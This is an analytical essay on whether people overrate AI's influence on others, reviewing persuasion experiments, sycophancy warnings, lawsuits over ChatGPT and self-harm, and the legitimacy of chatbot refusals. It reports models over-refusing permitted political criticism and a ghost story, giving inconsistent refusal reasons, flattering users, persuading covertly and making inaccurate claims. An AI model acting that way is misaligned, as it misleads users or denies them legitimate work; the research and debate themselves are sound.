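People who want chatbots to refuse requests for the sake of other users believe that AI output sways those users more than it sways themselves. They could be right, but surveys show only that the belief is common. Testing whether it is correct requires measuring actual influence.

### Overrating others and underrating oneself

In the Swiss deepfake survey, respondents gave an average rating of 4.70 out of 7 for influence on the population and 3.53 for influence on themselves. The Swiss population consists of people like the respondents, so the two averages would have matched if everyone had answered accurately.

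Let O and S now stand for these two averages, and let T be the true average influence on the population, supposing that someone could place it on the same scale. Then

average gap = O − S = (O − T) + (T − S)

O − T is how much people overrate the influence on others, and T − S is how much they underrate the influence on themselves. In the Swiss case, these add up to (4.70 − T) + (T − 3.53) = 1.17, whatever T is. If T is 3.53, people are right about themselves and overrate the influence on others. If T is 4.70, they are right about others and underrate the influence on themselves, as in the title *Right about others, wrong about ourselves?* (Douglas and Sutton, 2004). If T is 5.5, they underrate the influence on both others and themselves, but more so on themselves.

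People who overestimate how much AI output influences others want refusals to protect them from output that hardly affects them. If people instead underestimate its influence on themselves, they may be right that others need protection, but they also need it themselves.

An individual respondent who claims to be less influenced than average can be correct. At most half of a group can be less influenced than its median member, but far more than half can be below the average if AI affects a few people strongly. Suppose a chatbot moves one person in ten by 50 points and doesn't move the rest. The average effect is 5 points, so nine of the ten can truthfully say that they are less influenced than average. But if the tenth person accurately reports 50, the self-ratings also average 5. A positive average gap in a representative sample therefore means that some people are wrong, but it doesn't show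 who they are or which of their two answers is wrong. This argument does not apply when respondents judge a group unlike themselves, as when ChatGPT users estimate the effect on society.

Lyons (2022), in *Why we should rethink the third-person effect*, argues that self-reported difference scores are a poor measure of bias because some people's confidence may be justified. Research that compares confidence with performance finds both bias and justified confidence. In a study described by the University of Utah, Americans judged whether headlines were accurate and then rated their own ability at the task. About 90% considered themselves above average, and three in four overestimated their ability. But spotting a false headline is a different skill from resisting a persuasive chatbot, so experiments that measure how much AI changes people's views provide better evidence.

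### How far AI moves people

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest experiments, which involved 76,977 British adults, 19 models and 707 political positions. Participants rated their agreement with a position from 0 to 100, talked with a model instructed to persuade them, and then rated their agreement again. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average. A control group had no persuasive conversation.

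In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) ran two experiments with 19,145 participants on the minimum wage and college tuition for illegal immigrants. They counted how many more people took the chatbot's side, so a small step from neutral to mild support counted as much as a complete conversion. The effects they report in points are therefore not comparable with those of Hackenburg and colleagues.

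Both teams studied people who had agreed to discuss politics with a chatbot. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested something closer to ordinary use in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They built a chatbot and paid 3,160 American voters to use it for whatever they liked. For some participants, they secretly instructed the chatbot to argue against the participant's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject could come up naturally. Others used a normal version and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

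| Study | What participants encountered | Average shift toward the AI's side | When measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hackenburg and colleagues | A 200-word message written by AI | 6 to 7 points out of 100 | Right afterwards |
| Hackenburg and colleagues | A conversation with GPT-4o or GPT-4.5 | 9 to 11 points out of 100 | Right afterwards |
| Hackenburg and colleagues | The most persuasive combination of methods | 16 points out of 100 | Right afterwards |
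| Chen and colleagues | A conversation with one of seven models | 12% to 20% more of the participants | Right afterwards |
| Velez and colleagues | One openly persuasive conversation | 21% more of the participants | Right afterwards |
| Velez and colleagues | Eight weeks of covert persuasion | 1% more of the participants (not significant) | End of the eight weeks |

These are large effects for political persuasion. On immigration, Chen and colleagues found that chatbots persuaded 20% of participants, while a real campaign advertisement persuaded 14%. In Hackenburg and colleagues' first experiment, 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect, or three to four points, remained after a month. Chen and colleagues measured opinions only right after the conversation.

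The 200-word message is the closest match to the Facebook posts that chatbots sometimes refuse to write, because its readers never talk to the AI. It had about two-thirds of the effect of a conversation. The researchers asked participants to read it, whereas people can scroll past a real post.

The covert chatbot had so little effect partly because basic income rarely came up. Four in ten participants in that group never saw it mentioned, even after the researchers added features that steered people toward economic topics. But participants whose earlier conversations offered the most openings for the subject encountered the arguments more than twice as often as those whose conversations offered the fewest, and they were no more persuaded. A passing mention of a policy is evidently much less persuasive than a long argument about it. On a more sensitive three-question scale, Velez and colleagues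 did detect a small effect, about a tenth as large as that of the open conversation.

A smaller study seems to contradict the finding that conversations persuade. Jiang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond One-Way Influence*, recruited 266 Americans, most of whom debated a controversial topic for at least ten minutes with a chatbot that took the opposite side. The debaters' opinions moved 0.12 points more than a control group's on a five-point scale, or 0.18 points more if the chatbot had personal information about them, but neither difference was statistically significant.

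The control group, however, had read a statement against their own position, so the study tests whether debating an AI persuades people more than reading an argument does. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, that advantage was only about 3 points out of 100, or 0.12 on a five-point scale. The two results agree, but the comparison is limited because Jiang and colleagues counted movement in either direction. Their study was also too small to detect an effect of that size.

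These averages don't show whether some people are much easier to persuade than others. Hackenburg and colleagues found that tailoring arguments to each person added only about 0.4 points, and they conclude that people do not differ greatly in which messages persuade them. But this result doesn't rule out a more gullible group, because people who are persuaded by every message wouldn't need tailored ones. Velez and colleagues looked for such a group among people who already trusted their chatbot. The covert effect was somewhat larger for them, but the difference was not significant.

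A change of opinion is also weak evidence of what people will do. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) examines behaviour such as signing petitions and finds no correlation between AI's effects on attitudes and its effects on behaviour. The figures on opinion therefore can't confirm or dispel the fear that a chatbot will push other people into acting.

### Whether people notice their own change

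If people underrate AI's influence on themselves, some should change their minds without realising it. *Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, 2024) reports evidence of this from two experiments with 2,582 people. Participants wrote about social issues while an AI that favoured one side suggested how to complete their sentences. Their attitudes moved toward the AI's position. According to Scientific American, they tended not to notice that their views had changed or think the suggestions were biased.

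Shoppers may misjudge AI's influence in a similar way. In *First Impressions* (Wang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026), 278 Americans rated products before and after seeing an AI summary of customer reviews and the reviews themselves. They consistently called the reviews more helpful, even though the summaries sometimes changed their ratings more. Wang and colleagues conclude that people often underestimate the summaries' influence. The evidence is indirect, because a person can find a source unhelpful and still know that it affected her.

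People sometimes notice when an AI influences them. In *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026), an AI that used details of a person's situation changed participants' decisions, and they said they felt more influenced by it, with their average rating of its influence rising from 4.46 to 5.20. In Velez and colleagues' study, participants with the covert chatbot were slightly more likely to say that it was trying to persuade them, and less willing to recommend it.

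On balance, this research supports the idea that people underrate AI's influence on themselves, at least when the influence is subtle. It compares actual change only with people's beliefs about themselves, so it can't show whether they also overrate AI's influence on others. The persuasion experiments can't show this either, because a survey answer of 5 out of 7 doesn't correspond to any particular number of points of actual change.

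### Whether awareness protects people

People who know that chatbots can mislead may feel safer than people who don't. Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, tested whether a warning protects people from a sycophantic chatbot, one that flatters users and agrees with them even when they are wrong. In the study, 2,610 people discussed a quarrel from their own lives with a chatbot instructed to treat the participant's behaviour as justified. Some saw no label, and some saw a label with only the information that the chatbot was an AI. Others saw a warning that it might validate them even when they were wrong, and some of this group were also warned about harm to relationships and wellbeing.

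The warnings about flattery lowered participants' trust in the chatbot and made it seem less objective. But the warnings did not significantly reduce participants' belief that they had been in the right or increase their willingness to repair the relationship. Ibrahim and colleagues offer the third-person effect as one explanation. Users may accept that a chatbot flatters other people into misjudging a quarrel but doubt that it is doing the same to them.

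The contrast between perception and influence is less sharp than the paper's title suggests. The warnings lowered perceived objectivity by 0.11 standard deviations, which was significant, and lowered participants' belief that they were right by 0.08 to 0.09, which was not. These estimates are similar, and the data are compatible with the belief falling by up to 0.2. The experiment shows that the warnings gave people little protection, but it doesn't rule out a small effect.

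Warnings worked better against political persuasion. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) told some of their 3,208 American participants that developers or others can prompt a chatbot to persuade and that it may present information selectively. The warning cut the change in participants' views by about half. It may help more in politics because people can discount an argument once they suspect its source, whereas a flattering chatbot tells them what they already want to believe. But warnings also failed in the autocomplete research. Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, told Scientific American that "nothing helped".

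Orchinik and Rand found that a short warning cut a chatbot's effect by about half. People who already understand how chatbots persuade may therefore be less affected than people who don't, which gives some support to those who consider themselves harder to influence. But the chatbot still influenced people who had just read the warning.

### Harm to a vulnerable minority

Experiments that measure average influence can't settle whether chatbots endanger a small number of users. If a chatbot seriously harmed one user in 100,000 and nobody else, even an experiment with 76,977 participants would probably miss the harm. Most people would then be right to say the danger was greater for others than for themselves.

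The best-known case is that of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California who died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI that August. They allege that ChatGPT discouraged him from confiding in his family, gave him information about methods and offered to help him write a note. In an amended complaint, they also allege that OpenAI had earlier dropped a rule that ChatGPT should refuse to discuss self-harm and instructed it instead to keep such conversations going.

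OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused his death. In its court response of November 2025, it argued that he had suicidal thoughts long before he used ChatGPT, that he got around its safeguards, and that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. Both sides accept that he discussed suicide with the chatbot at length. On the day his parents sued, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations. The two sides dispute whether those conversations caused his death and whether a firmer refusal would have prevented it.

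Families and users filed seven more lawsuits against OpenAI in November 2025. Four concerned suicides, and three of the four people who died were adults aged 23 to 48. The other three suits alleged that ChatGPT had fostered delusions or caused other psychological harm. These are also allegations, but they suggest that age alone does not identify the users at risk.

Lawsuits can't show how common such harm is. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users at the time, so that was over a million people a week. ChatGPT didn't necessarily harm them, and it may have helped some, but even a rare failure in these conversations could affect many people.

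A person in crisis may be no easier to persuade about taxes or immigration than anyone else, so someone can worry about these users without thinking them gullible.

### Which worries the evidence supports

People have good reason to worry that a chatbot instructed to persuade will change the minds of those who talk with it at length. They also have reason to worry that it will mislead those users, since about 30% of the chatbot's factual claims were inaccurate in Hackenburg and colleagues' most persuasive combination, compared with 16% on average. But the participants in these experiments were mostly ordinary adults, so people who worry about others for these reasons should usually worry about themselves as well.

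There is much less evidence for the fear that chatbots are quietly changing other people's politics in everyday use. Velez and colleagues tried for eight weeks to produce such an effect and barely succeeded. However, they studied only one policy, and even a shift of one percentage point could decide a close election.

The experiments don't show that the typical stranger is more easily influenced than the typical person who worries about strangers. Concern for people in crisis doesn't depend on that comparison. The possible harm to them is grave enough to justify precautions in conversations about self-harm and delusions, even before a court decides what ChatGPT did in any one case, but it isn't a reason to refuse to write a political flyer.

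## Whether public support makes a developer's refusals legitimate

A developer whose chatbot refuses to mock religion could cite the 33-country survey, in which fewer than half of respondents in every country would let AI produce content that offends religious beliefs. Whether this is a good defence depends on what makes a company's rules legitimate. Some people think a developer should follow widely shared expectations. Others, following Ronald Dworkin, give no weight to preferences about what other people may have. On a middle view, public support counts, but its weight depends on people's reasons and how the developer consulted them.

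### Following widely shared expectations

More than a billion people use AI systems, and a chatbot has to respond somehow when one of them asks for a joke about a prophet. If the developer ignores public opinion, its staff's preferences decide the response, which is not neutral either. Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) argue in *Collective Constitutional AI* that developers should not make such decisions alone, since the values that models express tend to reflect a limited part of society. They draw on the philosopher Iason Gabriel, who thinks designers should look for principles that people widely regard as fair rather than the one true moral theory. People may accept a rule they dislike if nobody had an unfair advantage in choosing it.

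A company also has less to justify than a state does. A legal ban applies to everyone in the country, but someone whose chatbot refuses to write a joke can write it herself or ask another company's chatbot. Newspapers likewise turn down letters without violating anyone's freedom of speech.

This argument fails if the main providers all refuse the same things. In the Oversight Board's test they did not, at least for political criticism. The table shows the share of requests for critical flyers and poems that each of eight of the ten models refused.

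| Model | Permissive places | Restrictive places |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 Fast | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 23% | 24% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1% | 30% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 30% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4% | 30% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 7% | 35% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 16% | 59% |

A user who wanted a flyer criticising the Thai king could therefore get one, even from a different Google model. Users had much less choice if they wanted material that justified violence or endorsed it in satire, because the models together refused more than nine in ten of those requests.

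But a user can benefit from this variety only if she knows about it. Someone using her bank's or employer's assistant may not know which company's model refused her request, or that another model would have answered it.

The two halves of the argument also conflict. If every developer followed the same public opinion, they would all refuse the same things, and users would lose the alternatives that made private rules acceptable. Defenders can reply that this would happen only where opinion is very one-sided, and that people can download and modify some models, including Llama. That reply holds as long as some developers are free to depart from the majority view. A company may therefore be entitled to refuse a request because the public supports refusal, without every company being obliged to refuse it.

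### Dworkin's argument against external preferences

Dworkin started from preference utilitarianism, under which a policy is better the more it satisfies people's preferences overall. He thought its appeal came from equality, because everyone's preferences count on the same scale and only their strength affects their weight.

Ronald Dworkin's *Taking Rights Seriously* (1977) distinguishes personal preferences, which are about what one gets oneself, from external preferences, which are about what others get. Suppose a town must choose between a swimming pool and a theatre, and some people who never swim want the pool because they admire athletes. If the council counts these external preferences, swimmers benefit from their admirers' preferences as well as their own, and theatregoers may lose even if more people would use a theatre than a pool.

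The same thing can happen with a chatbot. Imagine 100 people with equally strong preferences. Thirty want it to write religious satire, and ten don't want such satire in their social media feeds. The other sixty would neither request it nor see it, but think nobody should have it. The satire wins by 30 to 10 if only personal preferences count, but loses by 30 to 70 if all preferences do. The sixty decide the result even though it doesn't affect what they read or write.

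Dworkin's *Is There a Right to Pornography?* (1981) explains why a utilitarian should leave the sixty out. In one example, many people love a woman called Sarah and want her preferences to count twice. A constitution that gave her double weight would plainly treat others unequally. But a government that counts her admirers' wishes gives her much the same advantage while appearing neutral.

Dworkin's other example is a Nazi who wants Jews to have fewer of their preferences satisfied because they are Jews. Under utilitarianism, everyone's preferences deserve equal weight, so the Nazi is wrong about justice. A utilitarian cannot consistently tell officials to oppose the Nazi's theory and also to satisfy the preference that expresses it. Dworkin thought the same was true of less hateful preferences, including the wish that other people not read pornography because it is degrading.

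Since officials cannot easily remove external preferences from political decisions, Dworkin proposed rights that override the results. One is the right to moral independence, which says that people should not lose goods or liberties just because others consider their ideas about how to live ignoble or wrong. This right applies even if a restriction would make the community better off overall.

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart replied in *Between Utility and Rights* (1979), which Nino reprinted in *Rights* (1992), that no one's preferences count twice. On his view, a person who wants Sarah to do well has one preference, and ignoring it would treat that person unequally. Hart also denied that being outvoted insults a minority, since the result shows only that the minority was too small to outweigh the majority.

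Dworkin answered that preferences differ from votes because Sarah's admirers don't use up their influence by supporting her. All their wishes for themselves still count. He accepted Hart's description of an outvoted minority when the case for a ban rests on something like public safety. But he argued that if the ban is justified only when the majority's disgust is counted, the minority suffers because others find its way of life disgusting.

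Another critic, the lawyer Michael Winger, objected in a letter to The New York Review of Books that arguments for welfare programmes and charity must also depend on external preferences. Dworkin's 1981 essay answers this well. Citizens may vote out of concern for others, and a democracy could hardly pass welfare programmes if they didn't. Dworkin objects only to using the fact that people want something as part of the proof that it is just. The case for welfare is that poor people need it, and that case would be just as strong if few voters cared.

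Someone who says that chatbots should withhold advice on extreme dieting because it injures teenagers is making a claim that a developer can check. Under Dworkin's argument, the injuries justify the refusal if she is right, but her wish alone is not enough to justify it.

The argument leaves public support only the role of settling disagreements about which claims are right, since somebody has to decide. Dworkin acknowledged that a more modest theory, which counts preferences only to choose a political system, would escape the contradiction he described. A developer could similarly use votes as a fair way to choose a rule without treating them as proof that the rule is just.

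### How Dworkin's argument applies to a private company

The right to moral independence applies more directly to offence than to third-person perception. Someone who wants refusals because she finds certain jokes disgusting is judging how other people live, while someone who wants them because she thinks others are easily fooled may not be. The second person's preference is still external, but it rests on a factual belief, and Dworkin accepted restrictions that prevent real harm. He wrote that the government could restrict or perhaps even ban private use of pornography without violating the right if such use significantly increased violent crime.

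In practice, people's motives are mixed. Dworkin doubted that anyone could separate distaste from moral condemnation, even with better information, because the words we use for motives are too crude. The surveys have a similar problem, since people who find content offensive also tend to think it harms others. Dworkin would therefore allow a restriction only if it does no serious damage to the people it affects. For example, a city could confine pornography shops to certain districts if customers had to travel no further than they would for stereo equipment.

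A refusal that sends an adult to another chatbot resembles the longer journey to the shop. The harm is greater if no other chatbot will help, or if she doesn't know the first one withheld something. Dworkin was writing about governments, and a private company may have more freedom to act on its own tastes or those of its customers. But that difference matters less as people depend more on a few companies.

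### Mill's harm principle and Mchangama's contrast

John Stuart Mill's harm principle leads to a similar conclusion without relying on a theory of preferences. *On Liberty* (1859) argues that only harm to others justifies interfering with a person, and that the person's own good "is not a sufficient warrant". Mill exempted children, so the principle does not rule out stricter limits for teenagers.

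Mill applied the harm principle to the pressure of public opinion as well as to law, so developers can't dismiss it merely because they are private companies. But Mill also thought people may avoid those they disapprove of, and a printer who declines to print a pamphlet is using his own freedom. The principle therefore counts more strongly against the public forcing all developers to refuse than against one developer choosing to refuse.

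Mill argued that a newspaper may publish the opinion that corn dealers starve the poor, but that the state may punish someone who shouts the same opinion to an angry mob outside a corn dealer's house. By that standard, an essay criticizing a politician is acceptable, but a message urging a crowd to attack the politician's home is not. A chatbot often cannot tell which of these purposes a user has in mind.

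Dworkin objects that "harm" in the harm principle is ambiguous. If it means only physical or financial damage, the principle forbids many ordinary laws, such as planning rules. If it includes annoyance and distress, the principle permits almost any ban. If it includes damage to the general culture, the principle doesn't settle the dispute over pornography, because opponents of pornography claim that it does that kind of damage. Survey questions about "harmful" AI content have the same ambiguity, so a developer cannot use the results to show that the public has identified harm in Mill's sense.

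In his essay for FIRE, Jacob Mchangama contrasts two approaches to AI. Under "User Empowerment", generative AI is a neutral tool and the harm lies in what people do with it, so the law should punish fraud and harassment committed with AI but leave chatbots free to discuss controversial politics. Under "Preemptive Safetyism", some speech is inherently harmful and should be blocked before it exists. Mchangama concedes that the public largely favours strict limits, but replies that democracies "are not mere megaphones for majorities".

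User empowerment runs into difficulty because punishment sometimes comes too late, and sometimes there is nobody to punish. A prison sentence doesn't undo an attack with a homemade weapon, and a person in crisis who acts on a chatbot's advice hasn't committed fraud. Mchangama can accept refusals in such cases and still object to refusals of political satire, where the harm is much less certain. His contrast works better when applied separately to each kind of request than as a choice of one policy for all of them.

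### What people's reasons change

If the weight of public support depends on people's reasons, a developer has to ask why people support a refusal. Suppose most people want chatbots to refuse to write one-sided posts about immigration because they think such posts easily sway others. Their agreement might be evidence that the posts do sway others, since many people together can judge better than one.

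The eighteenth-century mathematician Condorcet worked out when a majority is likely to be right. If 1,001 people each have a 52% chance of being right, and make their mistakes independently, the majority will be right about 90% of the time. If each person's chance drops to 48%, that falls to about 10%. Third-person perception could cause such a drop if it leads people to overestimate how much others are influenced. It would push most of them toward the same mistake, so a larger majority would be no more reliable.

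No study has yet shown that people overrate AI's influence on others, so a developer cannot dismiss their support for refusals on that basis. The developer should measure how much the posts sway readers. If the effect is tiny, the support still shows what people want, but it is not good evidence of harm.

Correcting a different misperception could strengthen the case for refusals. There is better evidence that people underrate AI's influence on themselves. For example, a man might want chatbots to refuse to promote fake cancer cures because other patients might believe in them, then take a test and find that several such claims fooled him. He may now want the refusal for himself as well, which would make his preference partly personal and the rule no longer paternalistic toward him.

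A user who learned how easily an AI could mislead him might prefer a warning or a personal setting to a refusal, so a developer can't assume he would support refusals. The argument that users would agree if they knew how easily they could be misled would justify almost any rule. To claim the support of better-informed users, a developer has to inform them and ask again.

Support for protecting the victims of misuse, such as the targets of a homemade weapon or a sexual deepfake, doesn't depend on how easily anyone is swayed, so correcting beliefs about other people's gullibility should not change it. Mill and Dworkin could both accept protecting victims as a reason for a refusal, and it would justify the refusal even if most people disagreed. The developer would still need to show that the refusal prevents some misuse and doesn't block too many harmless requests.

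Fear of an election result can be a good or a bad reason for a refusal, depending on how the AI output would change votes. A fake recording of a candidate deceives voters, and everyone has an interest in an election without fraud. But someone who fears that an honest leaflet will persuade her neighbours to vote for the other party is not facing a harm that a developer should prevent, because losing an argument is part of democratic politics.

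Critics can object that elections count votes without asking for reasons, and that a company which sorts good reasons from bad could discard any majority it dislikes. People also don't always know why they support a rule. The best reply is that the developer should test the justification for the rule, not each supporter's motives. If it refuses to write certain posts because they sway readers, it should publish that reason, check whether the posts do sway readers, and drop the rule if they don't, which restrains the developer at least as much as the public.

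### How developers have consulted the public

Two developers have tried to base rules for their models partly on public input. Huang and colleagues describe an exercise that Anthropic ran in 2023 with the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) reports a later exercise about the Model Spec, OpenAI's document on how its models should behave.

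| | Anthropic, 2023 | OpenAI, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 1,002 American adults familiar with generative AI | About 1,000 people in 19 countries, all able to read English |
| Task | Vote on rules and suggest new ones | Rank four answers to each of 5 to 20 requests |
| Point of view | Rules for a widely used chatbot | The participant's own preference |
| Reasons | Not part of the vote | Participants explained their rankings |
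| Outcome | An experimental model | Some changes to the Model Spec |

Anthropic's participants proposed 1,127 statements, of which 275 remained after the researchers removed duplicates and unsuitable entries. An algorithm divided the participants into two groups with similar voting patterns. The researchers then scored each statement by multiplying the two groups' rates of agreement:

score = (share of group A that agrees) × (share of group B that agrees)

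The effective cut-off was 0.723, so a statement needed more than a simple majority to pass, although *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) calls the process a kind of majority rule. A statement that everyone in the larger group and 70% of the smaller one agreed with would score 0.70 and fail, even though about 89% of participants supported it.

The formula protects a large bloc of like-minded voters, but not every minority. One of the 75 resulting principles favoured the response that is "least scary". When Huang and colleagues asked the model trained on these principles for a very scary story about death, it declined, while a model trained on Anthropic's existing principles wrote one. The people who supported this principle may not have been thinking of an adult who wants a ghost story. A single example can't establish that the principle caused the refusal, but it shows that agreement on a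 general rule can leave a particular case unsettled.

Public input made the model more likely to refuse some questions and less likely to refuse others. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, the publicly trained model explained why it was real, while the other model declined to take a view. On questions from political opinion surveys, however, the publicly trained model refused more often. Human evaluators found the two models about equally helpful, and the publicly trained one showed less social bias in all nine categories tested. When Anthropic released Claude 3 in 2024, it said it had added a principle on disability rights from this research.

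The exercise avoided the hardest question about refusals, which is whether the common good or individual liberty should come first. The researchers dropped one statement that put the common good above individual preferences and another that put individual liberty above collective welfare, because the two groups did not agree on them. Under the final list, the model should give both the least harmful response and the one that most respects human autonomy, and it has to choose between them when they conflict.

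The votes also do not show whom participants wanted to protect. Participants were asked to help choose rules for a chatbot that "will be widely used and might have a significant effect". That wording encourages people to think about other users, but they were not asked separately about their own requests and those of strangers. Someone who voted against content about self-harm could have been thinking of herself, her children or the public.

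OpenAI's exercise came closer to measuring what people want for themselves, because participants ranked answers by their own preference. OpenAI then had an AI model rank the same answers according to the Model Spec, and people agreed with it about 80% of the time. The disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. The average is therefore least informative about the subjects on which people most often dispute refusals.

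Concern for others seems to have come later, from the company. OpenAI notes that participants might judge an erotic story without considering children's safety or emotional dependence. Its internal reviewers weighed the rankings against such risks, including the risk that permissive rules could allow large-scale manipulation. They adopted some proposals, deferred some and rejected others. Their concerns may be justified, but a developer cannot cite participants' preferences as support for restrictions that its staff added.

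OpenAI did not check with participants that the final proposals matched what they meant. It also admits that a process with many automated parts may not provide enough legitimacy. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* mentions earlier pilot studies with around 1,000 people, and its *Our approach to the Model Spec* reports continued investment in public feedback. Collecting explanations improved on votes alone. A later exercise could ask the same people about their own requests and a stranger's, show them evidence of the effects, and let them respond to the draft rule.

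### Refusals to criticise restrictive governments

The Oversight Board's July 2026 study is a hard case for the view that public support can justify refusals. The models were more than twice as likely to refuse requests for flyers and poems about leaders and governments in restrictive places as in permissive ones. The public had not asked for this difference in any of the surveys or public-input exercises.

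It is also unclear whose support would count, since the requests came from Australia. If most Thais wanted chatbots to protect their king from criticism, that would not obviously give a company the right to refuse an Australian. Dworkin would not count such support even within Thailand, because giving the king extra protection out of devotion resembles giving Sarah's preferences extra weight.

Danger to protesters is a better reason to refuse. When models gave an opinion on joining a protest, they were more likely to advise against it in restrictive places, often because of the legal and physical risks. But an adult who understands the risk may choose to take it, and Mill would not let others stop her for her own good. A flyer that exposed other people to arrest would be different. A general refusal to criticise a ruler does not distinguish between these cases.

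The models' explanations for their refusals are inconsistent. Claude Sonnet 4.5's stated reason for refusing to write a flyer against Turkey's president was that it could not target political figures from any country, yet it wrote one against Donald Trump every time. Gemini 3 Pro cited Thailand's law against insulting the monarchy, which did not apply to the researchers.

Perhaps nobody chose these refusals. *AI chatbots at risk of fueling government restrictions on online speech* (Tang, 2026) describes a separate *Nature* study, which found that state influence over text in other languages can affect American-built models. When asked whether China is a democracy, ChatGPT said in English that people generally don't consider it one, but said in Chinese that it depends on the definition. The researchers found no evidence that governments had tried to influence chatbots on purpose, but state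 control of the press could still have shaped the training data.

Restrictive laws cannot fully explain the Board's results. Taiwan strongly protects free speech, but it had the fifth-highest refusal rate of the ten places. The overall pattern is still hard to defend, because a company that doesn't know why its model refuses cannot give users a reason to accept the refusal.

The Oversight Board bases its judgement on international human rights standards, which protect political criticism whatever the majority thinks. Under the UN's guiding principles for business, companies should look for ways to respect human rights when local law conflicts with them. The Board therefore wants developers to disclose government requests that affect their models, publish rules for handling them, and tell users when a law or company policy has caused a refusal. It also wants developers to look for restrictions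 that ended up in their models by accident.

### Distrust of the rule-makers

Some people who want limits on AI also distrust those who might set them. In FIRE's poll of American voters in May 2025, 69% were at least moderately worried that the government would turn AI rules against critics of elected politicians. Mchangama reports that 41% in the same poll put protection from misinformation ahead of free speech, so at least 10% must have held both views.

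Mchangama concludes that the public seems willing to give power over misinformation to those it distrusts most. People can hold both attitudes consistently. Someone who wants a police force but fears it will abuse its powers will support it only under certain conditions. Anyone who cites public support for AI limits should count such conditions as part of that support.

People can also distrust the government on AI for different reasons. Mchangama cites a Pew survey in which nearly six in ten Americans thought the government would not regulate AI adequately. Some of them presumably feared too little regulation, whereas FIRE asked about the misuse of rules. Neither result shows that people want fewer refusals.

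FIRE asked about the government, so its question doesn't measure trust in developers. A company's refusals may appeal to people who don't want officials to decide. But governments can influence what companies refuse. In 2024, the Indian government accused Google of breaking the law after Gemini gave an unflattering answer about Prime Minister Narendra Modi. According to FIRE's essay, Google restricted the chatbot's answers about him for much of that year.

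Officials can also distrust companies. *Chilling Political Dissent* (Calvert, 2026) discusses a policy statement that the US Federal Trade Commission proposed in July 2026. The commission was concerned that AI companies secretly train models to give ideologically distorted answers to factual questions. Calvert considers that premise speculative but sees the Oversight Board's findings as a real problem. To act on its concern, the commission would have to judge which answers are distorted. A government agency making that judgement is close to what FIRE's respondents feared.

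Dworkin gave a reason to take this fear seriously even when a restriction could be justified in principle. Officials might use an acceptable judgement, such as that a book has little literary value, to hide contempt for the people who read it. He thought a society might therefore forbid officials to make some judgements at all. Similarly, a developer could allow criticism of every government, so that neither its staff nor an official has to decide which rulers deserve protection.

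For refusals that remain, a developer can give people ways to check its power. It can publish the exact rule, report government pressure, let outsiders test whether the model applies the rule evenly, and let users appeal. A user who learns that a chatbot withheld a flyer because of Thai law can object to that reason or go elsewhere. Llama 4 Maverick answered many requests with only "I can't help with that", so users had no stated reason to object to.
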